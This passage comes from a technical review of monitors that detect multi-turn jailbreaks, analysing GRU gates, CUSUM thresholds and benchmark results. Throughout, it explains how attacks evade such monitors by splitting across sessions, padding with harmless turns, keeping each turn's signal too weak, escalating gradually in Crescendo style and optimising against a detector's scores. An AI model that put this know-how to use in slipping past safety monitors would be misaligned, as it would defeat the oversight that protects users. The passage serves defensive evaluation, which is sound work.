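Because each update of a GRU keeps only a share 1 − zₜ of the old state, the candidate from turn s still has this weight in the state at turn t:

zₛ × (1 − zₛ₊₁) × (1 − zₛ₊₂) × … × (1 − zₜ).

If every gate is 0.1, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the original contribution remains after 20 turns. If every gate is 0.5, about one millionth remains.

A permanently low gate doesn't solve this, because it also limits how much enters the state. With the gate at 0.1, the candidate's weight starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.012 after 20 turns. At 0.01, the state fades much more slowly, but the candidate's weight after 20 turns is only 0.008. A learned gate can open to 0.9 for a revealing message and drop to 0.01 for the next 20, which leaves a weight of 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.74. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on how long a GRU can remember.

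A GRU also carries old information forward through its candidate state. In the earlier toy GRU, with an update gate of 0.5 and a recurrent weight of 0.8, each turn keeps 0.5 of a small state directly and another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through the candidate. The network therefore keeps about 90% of the state per turn, compared with 50% through the gate alone.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, explain gates as time scales. They derive the form a recurrent network must have to process the same signal when it arrives more slowly or at a varying speed, and the resulting update rule is very close to the GRU's. With a gate value of z, the network retains information for roughly 1/z steps, so a gate of 0.1 corresponds to about ten turns. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) follows the same derivation and gives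 every unit its own gate, so some entries of the state can change quickly while others change slowly.

The derivation gives a way to choose the gate's starting bias. A gate whose bias starts at zero has a value of about 0.5 and a memory of about two turns. For a memory of T turns, Tallec and Ollivier recommend starting the bias at −ln(T − 1), which is about −4.1 for 60 turns. They draw a different T for each unit to cover a range of time scales. In tests on LSTMs, this worked much better than the usual starting values when the network had to reproduce symbols after 500 or 2,000 steps, but it made little or no difference on tasks with short dependencies.

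Albrethsen and colleagues don't mention such a starting value for DeepContext. Their optimiser typically moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per update, so in 854 updates at 0.00001 a bias would move by only about 0.01. The gates could still change considerably, because each one adds up thousands of weighted inputs, but the model would have to learn long memory mostly through its weights on those inputs.

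Tallec and Ollivier also tested recurrent networks on sequences with blanks between the meaningful characters. When the number of blanks was constant, gated networks solved the task perfectly. This is encouraging for dilution, but blanks are much easier to recognise than small talk. The meaningful characters also kept their full strength, whereas spreading a signal over more turns makes each revealing turn weaker.

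### The weakest signal that the toy GRU can detect

The toy GRU shows why weaker turns are a separate problem. Seven messages of 0.3 took its state past the alarm threshold of 0.6. Fourteen messages of 0.15 have the same total, 2.1, but bring the state only to 0.47. If such messages continued indefinitely, the state would settle near 0.50 and never set off the alarm.

The state settles where it equals the candidate, so that another identical message no longer changes it. With x for the embedding of each message, this means h = tanh(x + 0.8h). Solving for x gives the input needed to hold the state at a level h:

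x = artanh(h) − 0.8h.

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. At the alarm threshold of 0.6, this gives 0.693 − 0.480 = 0.213. A constant input below 0.213 never sets off the alarm, however many turns the conversation has.

Raising the recurrent weight from 0.8 to 1 lowers this minimum to 0.693 − 0.600 = 0.093. The messages of 0.15 then set off the alarm at turn 12. But the state also climbs higher in harmless conversations:

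| Embedding of every message | Final state, recurrent weight 0.8 | Final state, recurrent weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

With a recurrent weight of 1, a small state barely fades from turn to turn, so even weak inputs add up. A harmless user whose messages score 0.05 ends up close to the alarm threshold, and one whose messages score 0.10 eventually crosses it. Forgetting makes slow attacks harder to detect, but it also prevents false alarms in long harmless conversations.

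The update gate affects only how quickly the state reaches its final value, because the gate doesn't appear in the equation for that value. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a developer can adapt a trained gated network to a uniformly slower signal by rescaling its gates, and *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) studies such adjustments. In the toy example, dividing the gate by three would stretch the same rise over about three times as many turns, but the minimum input would remain 0.213. Longer memory alone therefore doesn't help against messages that are individually too weak.

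A different choice of weights can separate weak signals from harmless messages. With a bias of −0.1 inside the tanh and a recurrent weight of 1.5, messages of 0.05 push the state down, while messages of 0.15 push it up and set off the alarm at turn 11. The bias acts as a baseline that the network subtracts from every message. However, a long harmless stretch takes the state down to −0.88, which makes the network respond too weakly to later evidence. A floor at zero would fix this, and the standard statistical method for detecting a change has one.

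### The shortest possible delay

Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that deals with raising an alarm as soon as possible while observations are still arriving. In its basic problem, described by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the detector has to detect the change without raising too many false alarms.

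The evidence in one observation is its log-likelihood ratio,

ℓₜ = ln(probability of the observation after the change / probability before it).

For example, if a certain score occurs in 30% of attack messages and 10% of harmless ones, it contributes ln 3 = 1.1. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds these values but never lets the total drop below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ).

It raises the alarm when G reaches a level b. In harmless conversations, ℓ is negative on average, so G stays near zero. During an attack, ℓ is positive on average, and its average equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how different the two distributions are. G can't fall below zero, so a long harmless stretch can't offset later evidence of an attack.

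If α is the permitted number of false alarms per turn, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

ln(1/α) / D

when α is small, and CUSUM achieves it. To see what this means for weak signals, suppose message scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises their average by μ. Then D = μ²/2. With one false alarm per 1,000 turns, the formula gives:

| Rise in average score, μ | D | Average delay in turns | Total rise by then |
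|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55.3 | 27.6 |

Halving the signal per turn quadruples the delay, so the detector needs twice as much total signal. The formula is approximate for short delays, but the trend is clear. A delay of 55 turns is longer than any attack in DeepContext's test.

If the signal is strong enough, false alarms can be made much rarer with a relatively small increase in delay. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between CUSUM's false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold b, while the delay grows only in proportion to b. Going from one false alarm per thousand turns to one per million therefore only doubles the delay. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that if an adversary weakens the signal as the false-alarm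 limit becomes stricter, the delay can grow in proportion to the time between false alarms rather than to its logarithm.

The theory also assumes that the detector has the correct distributions. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to detecting when a language model starts making things up. A CUSUM that assumed normal distributions for 33 features took 41 tokens to react, far longer than the theoretical minimum, because the assumption was wrong. Nobody has exact distributions for attack and harmless messages either. A trained network can approximate them better, but the theoretical minimum still applies to it.

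Chats also end, whereas classical theory assumes an endless stream. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore measures delay as a fraction of the sequence and false alarms as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags. These measures are easier to apply to conversations than the average time between false alarms.

### CUSUM also has a weakest detectable signal

In SafeDream, Yan and colleagues apply CUSUM to jailbreaks by converting each turn's risk score r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and subtracting the average log-odds in harmless conversations. They describe CUSUM as provably optimal, but the proof requires true log-likelihood ratios, which are negative on average in harmless conversations. SafeDream's subtraction makes the harmless average zero, so CUSUM's running total doesn't tend to fall back after a few chance increases.

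Suppose the harmless values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm level is 7. A standard approximation gives an average of about 67 turns before a false alarm. Subtracting an extra 0.5 per turn would extend this to about 7,000 turns, but an attack that raises the average value by less than 0.5 would then no longer build up in the total. Choosing the baseline therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the recurrent weight in the toy GRU.

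SafeDream's test conversations were probably too short for spreading a signal over more turns to matter much. On one of its three benchmarks, they averaged about 8.7 turns. On average, SafeDream raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first openly harmful reply. It also flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations.

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, examined the weakest-signal problem. He inserted commands into the records of tool-using agents and kept only those that a separate detector scored below its alarm threshold of 0.50. A CUSUM then added up each score's excess over a baseline of about 0.43, the median harmless score, so an inserted command could add at most about 0.07 to the total.

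In tasks involving code repositories, the inserted commands usually raised the total more than harmless insertions did (AUROC 0.708), but this is weak evidence because there were only four attacks and six harmless controls. But in a broader set of tasks, such as file downloads, the inserted commands scored between 0.39 and 0.43 and harmless insertions between 0.42 and 0.45, so the commands added nothing to the total. Changing the baseline didn't help. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a difference between attack and harmless scores but can't create one. This follows from the arithmetic of CUSUM, so it doesn't depend on the small sample.

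### Fixed total or fixed signal per turn

Whether more turns make detection harder depends on how the evidence changes as the conversation gets longer. Suppose a detector adds up scores from T turns, and each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√T, because independent errors partly cancel.

If the attack has a fixed total signal S, the signal-to-noise ratio of the sum is

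S / (σ√T).

If each turn has a fixed signal μ, the total is μT and the ratio is

μT / (σ√T) = μ√T / σ.

The table uses σ = 1 and compares a fixed total signal of 6 with a fixed signal of 1.5 per turn, so both cases start with the same ratio at four turns. The recall figures hold for normal noise and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations of the same length.

| Turns | Ratio, fixed total | Recall | Ratio, fixed signal per turn | Recall |
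|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 2 | 37% | 4.5 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 20% | 6 | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 1 | 9% | 9 | over 99.9% |

Spreading an attack over more turns makes it harder to detect only if its total signal grows more slowly than the square root of the number of turns. If quadrupling the number of turns doubles the total signal, the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. With enough turns, an attack with a fixed total signal becomes almost undetectable, while one with a fixed signal per turn becomes obvious. Many attacks may fall between these extremes.

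Dilution, by contrast, harms a selective detector much less than a plain sum. Suppose four turns carry a signal of 1.5 each and 32 unrelated turns carry none. A detector that adds up all 36 scores has a ratio of 1, as in the bottom row of the table, while one that adds up only the four relevant scores still has a ratio of 3. Gates and attention can both make this selection if the network has learned which turns to ignore.

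The encouraging results for a fixed signal per turn depend heavily on the noise being independent from turn to turn. A nurse who asks about drug doses will score above average at every turn, and those errors add up instead of cancelling. If any two scores in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the signal-to-noise ratio for a signal of 1.5 per turn rises only from 2.4 at four turns to 3.2 at 36, and cannot exceed 3.4. More turns show more clearly what a user talks about, but that doesn't help distinguish attackers from harmless users who talk about the same things.

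Ozmen and Majumdar derive a detection bound that contains the same ratio of separation to noise, but the separation they measured was too small for the bound to be informative.

### Which case fits jailbreaks?

Yan and colleagues expect risk to rise steadily over the turns of an attack. The synthetic examples of Mishra and colleagues also have this pattern, because each additional fragment raises their score by design. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) predicts no such rise for attacks based on personas and role-play, where polite and innocuous turns build up a harmful framing. Per-turn scores in these attacks should look the same as in harmless conversations, and the CUSUM monitor the paper tested did miss most successful jailbreaks.

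These positions concern scores that a detector computes for separate turns. But turns can be evidence together even if none is evidence alone. Suppose question A appears in 20% of attacks and 20% of harmless conversations, and so does question B. Neither question alone helps distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. Now suppose the attacks that contain one question always contain the other, while only 2% of harmless conversations contain both. The pair is ten times as common in attacks, so its log-likelihood ratio is ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

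A detector can include such evidence by judging every turn in the light of the earlier ones. The log-likelihood ratio of a whole conversation is exactly

Σₜ ln [Pr(xₜ | earlier turns, attack) / Pr(xₜ | earlier turns, harmless)].

This holds without any assumption of independence. In the example, the first question contributes zero and the second contributes 2.3. CUSUM over separate message scores would add zero both times. A GRU receives embeddings instead of scores, so it could detect the pair if its state still contains the first question when the second arrives. Corll's limit therefore applies to adding up scores, but not to every recurrent detector.

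The sum also shows that extending a conversation can't reduce the expected evidence available to an ideal detector, because it can always ignore the new turns. But an attack planned over 20 turns may still contain less evidence than one planned over five, because it isn't just the shorter attack with 15 turns added.

The total may not stay fixed. In many jailbreaks, the assistant model has to combine the earlier pieces into one harmful answer, so the information it needs must be in the conversation, where a detector can use it too. Longer conversations also give more opportunities for signs of an attack to appear, such as repeated refusals or returns to the same subject. Spreading an attack over more turns may also make it less reliable. Ozmen and Majumdar cite earlier research showing that language models perform worse as conversations get longer.

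The argument is weaker if the user combines the pieces outside the chat. The assistant model then never has to produce a combined answer, and the detector has to infer the user's aim from separate questions that may all have innocent uses. A fixed or slowly growing total signal seems more plausible here. The replies together may still show that the user has obtained enough to cause harm, which Shen and colleagues' harm-enabling labels are meant to capture.

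Neither scaling rule therefore fits all jailbreaks. If an attack needs a final combined answer, a detector that relates turns to each other probably has enough evidence to catch it, but a plain sum of message scores may still miss it. Measuring how total evidence grows with length would require attacks with the same aims but different numbers of turns.

### Conversations longer than the training data

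A detector trained only on short conversations may also fail on long ones because they can put its recurrent network into states it never reached in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) calls this the unexplored states hypothesis. Training on short sequences teaches a recurrent model to predict well from the states those sequences produce, but not necessarily from others.

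The paper supports this with experiments on newer recurrent language models, including a Mamba model originally trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. One remedy, state passing, starts some training sequences from the final state of another sequence instead of from zero. After only 100 training steps with this method, models handled sequences of about 32,000 tokens.

The entries of a GRU's state stay between −1 and 1, but they can form combinations that never occurred in training. If many of them drift slowly upwards during a long chat, the classifier may produce a high or low score for reasons unrelated to the messages. This is a realistic concern for jailbreak detectors because the chats they are trained on can be short. XGuard-Train, one of DeepContext's sources, averages only about five exchanges per chat.

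State passing might also work for a detector, but the labels have to account for the starting state. If a developer starts a harmless conversation from the final state of an attack and still labels it harmless, the network learns to disregard earlier evidence. Starting from the final states of harmless conversations would avoid this and expose the network to the states that long ordinary chats produce.

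*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) has a test design that would suit detectors. It trains models to track which of five entities has which of five states through 2 to 10 swaps, then tests them in separate bands of up to 19, 40 and 80 swaps. Every swap changes the correct answer, so the test measures whether the model keeps updating its state correctly. Detectors would also need a test in which most turns change nothing, to check whether they retain evidence through those turns.

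### Aims split across sessions

A recurrent model loses its memory of earlier turns if its hidden state resets to zero in a new conversation. If the toy GRU's seven messages of 0.3 are split four and three across two sessions, the states end at 0.454 and 0.372, and neither triggers the alarm. Better gates can't help, because the network never receives the earlier state.

Restarting also removes the advantage of a steady signal. With a signal of 1.5 per turn and independent noise, 36 turns give a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 in one session, but only 3.7 per session when split into six sessions of six turns. A detector that stores turns, like that of Hu and colleagues, would need access to earlier sessions, just as a GRU would.

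*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that extend over several sessions. It has two sets of 54 scenarios. The first buries the attack in other material, and the second includes 12 attacks that no single session reveals. A judge that saw only one session at a time lost about half its recall between the first set and the second. So did a model that received the messages from all sessions in one text, although the text was well within its input limit.

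Access to earlier sessions was therefore not enough. Azarafrooz did better with a memory that kept the 50 most suspicious fragments and passed only those to the same model. This was the only method whose recall held up on both sets. The evidence is preliminary, since he used one family of language models and didn't refine the instructions. He also works for Intrinsec AI, whose name is on the benchmark. A memory that ranks fragments individually could also miss two questions that are revealing only together.

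For a GRU, the closest equivalent would be to save the hidden state and use it to start the user's next session. This would take about 12 kilobytes per user in DeepContext. But a network that always started from a zero state in training might respond unpredictably to a saved one, so it would need training similar to state passing. A saved state that reflects suspicious earlier turns could also cause repeated false alarms for a harmless user. The method also fails if one person uses several accounts or several people share one.

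*MemHarmBench* (2026) tests whether harmful instructions an agent saved to memory in one session affect its behavior in the next, after the text that introduced them is gone. A detector that restarts with the new session has no record of the earlier text, but the agent may still act on what it saved. Carrying over the detector's state would preserve some evidence, and scanning the saved memory would let the detector examine the instructions themselves.

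## Tests on long and diluted conversations

The test sets for DeepContext and the Zscaler detector include long conversations, and one attack type in CRA-Bench hides a harmful request among harmless messages. But the papers on these detectors don't report how detection changes when the same attack takes more turns or has more unrelated messages around it. The closest experiment scored the same attacks through windows of different sizes, but it used a different kind of detector.

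### A harmful request among unrelated messages

The extended version of CRA-Bench includes attacks that Mishra and colleagues call context stuffing. The user sends long harmless messages on various subjects and puts one harmful request among them. The paired harmless conversation covers the same subjects without the request. The padding is meant to mislead detectors that rely on drift from the opening subject.

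| Detector | AUROC on context stuffing |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.255 |
| Highest subject drift at any turn | 0.792 |
| CRA-Net, length adversary | 0.974 |
| CRA-Net, no adversary | 1.000 |
| No recurrence, highest value of each feature | 1.000 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whole transcript | 1.000 |

The padding defeated the weighted sum but hardly affected CRA-Net, a small GRU that takes eight numbers per turn. However, detecting these attacks doesn't require memory, because each harmful request is complete in one message. A network that keeps only the highest value of each feature can find it, and one of those features is the score of an ordinary moderation filter. The result shows that CRA-Net can detect a clear signal among unrelated messages, but not that it can retain weak evidence across them.

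Every conversation also has eight user messages, so the amount of padding relative to the attack never varies. The generator behind CRA-Bench could support a better experiment because, for attacks that split a prohibited request into fragments, it has settings for 8, 12, 16 or 20 user messages and for 4, 6 or 8 fragments. A tester could change the two settings separately, but the released sets use only eight messages.

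Mishra and colleagues used longer conversations to measure speed. Calculating CRA-Net's input signals took 73 milliseconds per turn at 8 turns, 407 at 32 and 1,743 at 128, because their program recalculates the signals over the whole conversation each time. The GRU needed only 2.1 milliseconds for all 128 turns. A recurrent network takes the same time per turn however long the conversation is, but this saves little time if its inputs must be recalculated from the start at every turn.

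### Evasion tests without published results

Mishra and colleagues also describe three modifications to the attacks in their test set. One adds harmless messages between the user's fragments, another paraphrases the messages so that their embeddings shift less, and the third obscures names in the assistant model's replies. For each one, they planned to measure how much the risk score changed and how much later the alarm came.

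They list these stress tests among the evidence for their main claims, but the paper contains no results for any of the three, so it is unknown whether detection fell, or by how much. The first modification would have been the most useful here, because it dilutes an attack whose evidence is already spread over several messages. The paraphrased version of CRA-Bench can't replace the second modification, because they retrained CRA-Net on paraphrased conversations before testing it on them.

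### Attack types missing from training

Mishra and colleagues did publish results for unseen attack types. They trained CRA-Net on all types but one, then tested it on the one left out. The table gives AUROC for the version with a length adversary. In the last column, training included all five types.

| Attack type tested | Left out, 2 others in training, original wording | Left out, 2 others in training, paraphrased | Left out, 4 others in training, paraphrased | Included in training, paraphrased |
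|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.447 | 0.161 | 0.339 | 0.905 |
| Conditioning | 1.000 | 0.914 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Aggregation | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.418 | 0.971 |
| Persona | – | – | 0.745 | 0.864 |
| Context stuffing | – | – | 0.636 | 0.974 |

CRA-Net's score on context stuffing fell from 0.974 to 0.636 when that attack was missing from training. Training on other attacks with the same number of turns didn't teach it to find a harmful request among unrelated messages. Its score on fragmentation, which spreads the evidence most thinly, fell from 0.905 to 0.339. A score below 0.5 means that the detector ranked harmless twins above attacks more often than not.

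Detection worked in every version only for conditioning, in which the user wears down refusals. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to CRA-Net's ability to follow the decline in refusals whatever the subject. In the original wording, thresholds set on the other attack types failed for fragmentation and aggregation, flagging every harmless twin of these two.

Training on more attack types seemed to help. Average AUROC on the type left out of training rose from 0.384 with two types in training to 0.628 with four. But the second average includes persona and context stuffing, which the first does not. On the three types that both experiments cover, the average rose from 0.384 to 0.586. The number of conversations available for training and calibration also rose from 800 to 1,600, so the gain may come from more data as well as more variety.

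Methods designed to make the hidden state less specific to each attack type didn't solve the problem. With four types in training, CRA-Net DA raised the score on context stuffing to 0.762 but lowered the score on fragmentation to 0.259. A third version, which pushes the hidden states of different attack types towards similar statistics, scored 0.984 on persona but only 0.461 on context stuffing. The three versions' averages lie between 0.628 and 0.647, too close to show that any of them is better.

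Mishra and colleagues therefore don't claim that CRA-Net can detect unfamiliar attack types. These failures may be worse than those of a detector that uses text embeddings, because CRA-Net's eight numbers omit most of a message's content. But DeepContext has no published test of this kind, so there is no evidence that its embeddings avoid the problem.

### Gradient scores over longer windows

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* varies how much of a conversation the gradient-based detector GradSafe scores at once. GradSafe adds a short compliant reply such as "Sure" to the text and calculates the gradient for training on that reply. The score measures how closely the gradient's direction matches a reference direction from known unsafe prompts:

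score = cos(gradient of the text, unsafe reference).

The researchers left this formula unchanged. They either slid a window of one to seven user turns over each conversation and kept the highest score, or scored all the user turns together as a single text. The detector never received the assistant model's replies.

They tested it on the 537 human attacks in MHJ and on 2,000 WildChat conversations chosen to match the attacks in length. They also ran the automated attack Crescendo on 200 harmful aims and kept the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. The gradients came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and for a second test on the human attacks, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its own reference direction. The table gives AUROC:

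| User turns scored together | Human attacks, Llama | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

Scoring single turns worked best for human attacks on Llama, catching 50.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 40.0% for three-turn windows and 32.0% for the full history. The researchers attribute the lower detection rates on longer inputs to dilution, in which harmless turns pull the gradient away from the unsafe direction.

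A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a harmful message contributes a vector of length 1 in the unsafe direction, and each harmless message contributes a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it and to the others. The harmful message scores 1 alone, 0.82 together with two harmless messages, and 0.63 with six. Real gradients don't add up this neatly, because the language model processes the whole text together.

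The experiment is only indirect evidence of dilution. A wider window adds more of the same attack, including turns that may help it, rather than messages known to be unrelated. A direct test would insert harmless messages into a fixed attack. The Qwen results also don't fit the dilution explanation, since the full history worked slightly better than any window. However, the detector performed close to chance on Qwen throughout.

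Longer attacks were not harder to detect in this study. On Llama, single-turn scoring did better on conversations of seven or more user turns than on all lengths together. Many long human attacks probably contain at least one revealing message. The Llama result doesn't mean that lengthening an attack makes it easier to detect, because the long and short attacks in MHJ have different aims.

### Why successful Crescendo attacks scored so low

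Dilution can't fully explain the Crescendo results either. It would move the attacks' scores closer to those of harmless conversations, but with the longer windows, most attacks ranked below the harmless conversations. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that the attacker rarely stated the harmful request directly. The attacker's questions were formal and gradually narrowed the subject, and the harmful content appeared in the replies, which the detector didn't receive. Some real WildChat users, by contrast, wrote emotional or suspicious-looking messages.

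Conversation length may have made the result look worse. The successful Crescendo attacks had a median of three user turns, but the harmless chats in the comparison were matched to the longer MHJ attacks. A longer chat has more windows and so more chances of a high maximum score. This can't be the only cause, because AUROC was also just 0.316 when each conversation got a single score for its full history.

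A small number of blunt requests can make single-turn scoring appear better at detecting multi-turn attacks than it is. Besides the 149 successful Crescendo attacks, 51 runs crashed and left only the original harmful request as a one-message conversation. Including these crashed runs raised the AUROC of single-turn scoring from 0.502 to 0.586, so the researchers excluded them from their conclusions about multi-turn attacks.

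The choice of harmless conversations had an even larger effect. Three-turn windows separated the human attacks from 183 synthetic conversations with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.761 for WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. The synthetic conversations were easier to distinguish from attacks because they were polite, kept to ordinary subjects and mostly had two user turns.

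The researchers tried three remedies: subtracting a baseline for the surrounding context, removing directions common in harmless gradients, and building the unsafe reference from multi-turn attacks. None did better than plain three-turn scoring. They tested the last two only in small pilots, one with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, so the results don't rule out a better version of either.

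### What this implies for recurrent detectors

The decline with larger windows is better evidence about transcript concatenation than about recurrence. GradSafe processes the window as one text and has not learned from conversations which turns to ignore. DeepContext encodes each user message separately, so unrelated messages can't change the embedding of a harmful one. They can still weaken the harmful message's effect on the hidden state, but a GRU can learn to limit this by keeping its update gate nearly closed for unrelated messages.

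The Crescendo results are more relevant because they concern the input. Llama Guard 3, a very different detector, also ranked most of the successful attacks below harmless chats when it scored each user message separately, with an AUROC of 0.139. If the evidence is mainly in the replies, a GRU that encodes only user messages doesn't receive it either. But a GRU could learn how the questions build on each other, which neither detector was trained to do, so it may not fail as badly.

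In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with activation probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Existing probe designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. The new designs in the paper handled longer inputs, but they also needed varied training data to generalise broadly. If the same holds for recurrent detectors, a state that can retain early evidence won't be enough when the training conversations are short or too similar.

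Kramár and colleagues tested long prompts and multi-turn conversations as separate changes from the training data, all on cyber misuse. The distinction also matters for a GRU, because one very long message puts more text through the encoder but updates the state only once, while 50 short messages update it 50 times. A detector could handle one case well and fail on the other.

### Length results missing for DeepContext and Zscaler

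Albrethsen and colleagues argue that an attacker can defeat a sliding window by spreading an attack over more turns than the window covers. This is correct if the attack is recognisable only from turns that never appear in the window together. However, their comparison provides no example of this, since none of the four language models did better with more than the last five turns. Those models may have used the longer history badly.

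The argument also doesn't show that a GRU would succeed where the window fails. Albrethsen and colleagues say that DeepContext's fixed-size state gives consistent protection over long conversations in banking, healthcare and technical support, but they don't report recall by conversation length or any test with added harmless turns. DeepContext missed about 36 of the 210 attacks in its test, and its overall recall would be 83% even if those were the longest ones.

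A breakdown of recall by conversation length would be easy to publish but might not show whether length affects detection. If the test contained 20 attacks of more than 15 turns and DeepContext caught 16, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 58% to 92%. The long attacks also differ from the short ones in source and aim, and those differences, rather than length, might explain a difference in recall.

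The Zscaler test set is larger and includes groups created for this purpose. Hu and colleagues describe one as a test of signal dilution, in which a harmful message appears late in a long harmless conversation. They list the number of conversations in each group but publish no scores by group or length. The overall results leave a wide range of possibilities:

| Group in the Zscaler test | Conversations | Messages, both sides | Result consistent with the overall figures |
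|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations with a sudden harmful message | 268 | 19–31 | Recall from 0% to 100% |
| Long gradual escalation | 828 | 4–32 | Recall from 44% to 100% |
| Long harmless conversations | 278 | 4–102 | False-positive rate from 0% to 83% |

These ranges follow from the counts. The detector missed about 465 attacks, more than the whole first group, and raised about 231 false alarms. The extremes are unlikely, but results on diluted attacks could still be poor despite the high overall recall. The group names are also unreliable guides to length. The "long" escalation attacks are supposed to have at least 15 messages, but their listed range starts at four.

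Even with scores for each group, the test would reveal little about how well the model uses evidence from early in a conversation. The model keeps only the last 24 messages, so it reads less than a quarter of a 102-message conversation. In the dilution group, it discards at most the first seven messages, and the harmful message is deliberately placed late. The model may also have learned to associate late positions with harmful messages. Its cross-attention weight on message 21 was 16 times as high in jailbreaks as in harmless conversations, compared with 6 times at message 9. Moving the same harmful message to different positions would show whether the model relies on the message's position.

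### A fair test of spreading

A fair test would start with a fixed set of harmful aims and create several versions of an attack for each. Real traffic is a poor source for this. In 200,000 English WildChat conversations, Mishra and colleagues found only 59 escalating attacks that met their moderation-based definition. A tester would therefore have to create the attacks, using people or an automated attacker, and could choose their lengths:

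| Version of the attack | User messages that serve the aim | Unrelated user messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Diluted | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Spread | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The short and diluted versions contain the same harmful material, so comparing them measures the effect of unrelated messages. The diluted and spread versions have the same length, so comparing them measures the effect of dividing the aim more finely. Poor results on the diluted version would suggest forgetting or poor selection. Poor results on only the spread version would suggest that the signal in each message is too weak for the detector to accumulate.

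The tester should also vary where the unrelated messages appear. If a detector blocks at its first alarm, messages added after that alarm can't change the result. Putting all the unrelated messages at the end would therefore make almost any detector look resistant to dilution.

Each version must also still get the harmful answer from the assistant model when no detector is running. Suppose the short attack succeeds for 80 of 100 aims, and the detector stops 60 of these in time. The spread attack succeeds for 40 aims, and the detector stops 24. Recall falls from 75% to 60%, but the number of attacks that succeed despite the detector also falls, from 20 to 16, so the spread attack is harder to detect but less useful to the attacker. Tests should therefore report both recall and the number of attacks that succeed despite the detector. They should also compare recall on the aims for which every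 version succeeds, because the aims that still succeed after spreading may be unusual.

Every attack should have a harmless control of the same length, on a closely related subject and with the same unrelated messages. The detector should use one threshold for all lengths, as it would in deployment, and false alarms should be reported separately for each length. Otherwise, a detector whose score rises with every turn might seem good at catching attacks spread over many turns while flagging most long conversations.

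Using the same aims in every version also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 short attacks and 70 of the 100 spread versions, with 15 aims caught only in the short version and 5 only in the spread version. The 95% interval for the drop in recall is about 1 to 19 points. With different aims in each version, the interval would be about −2 to 22 points, which includes zero, so the test couldn't show that recall had fallen.

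The tester should then repeat the experiment with an attacker that receives the detector's scores and can revise its messages. The gradient study excluded attackers that optimise against its detector's score, so even its low Crescendo results don't measure the worst case. The tester should set a maximum number of attempts and report results for each number up to it, because the attacker's success rate in the TurnGate experiments more than doubled between one round of attempts and five.

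To test whether recurrence helps, the tester would give the same turn embeddings and training data to a GRU, a model limited to the last five turns, and a network that keeps all the embeddings. The results would best support DeepContext's argument if, at the same false-alarm rate, the GRU matched the five-turn model when the revealing messages were close together and beat it when they were more than five turns apart.

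## Running a detector on live conversations

Because attacks are rare in live traffic, most of DeepContext's alarms would probably be false. Suppose an operator runs it on 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are attacks, and its recall and false-positive rate stay at their test values of 83% and about 3.5%. It would flag 83 of the attacks and about 3,497 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. About 2.3% of the 3,580 flags would be correct, compared with 86% on the benchmark.

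Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common multi-turn jailbreaks are, so 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. Mishra and colleagues found 59 escalating attacks in 200,000 WildChat conversations, which is about a third of that rate. At the lower rate, only 0.7% of the flags would be correct. But their count relied on a moderation filter, which may have missed subtle attacks.

### The false-positive rate a useful flag needs

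Let π be the share of conversations that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

P = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

Solving for f gives the highest false-positive rate that still achieves a chosen P:

f = πr(1 − P) / [(1 − π)P].

With a recall of 83%, the limits are:

| Share of conversations that are attacks | 1 in 10 flags correct | 1 in 2 flags correct | 9 in 10 flags correct |
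|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 0.84% | 0.093% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.75% | 0.083% | 0.0092% |
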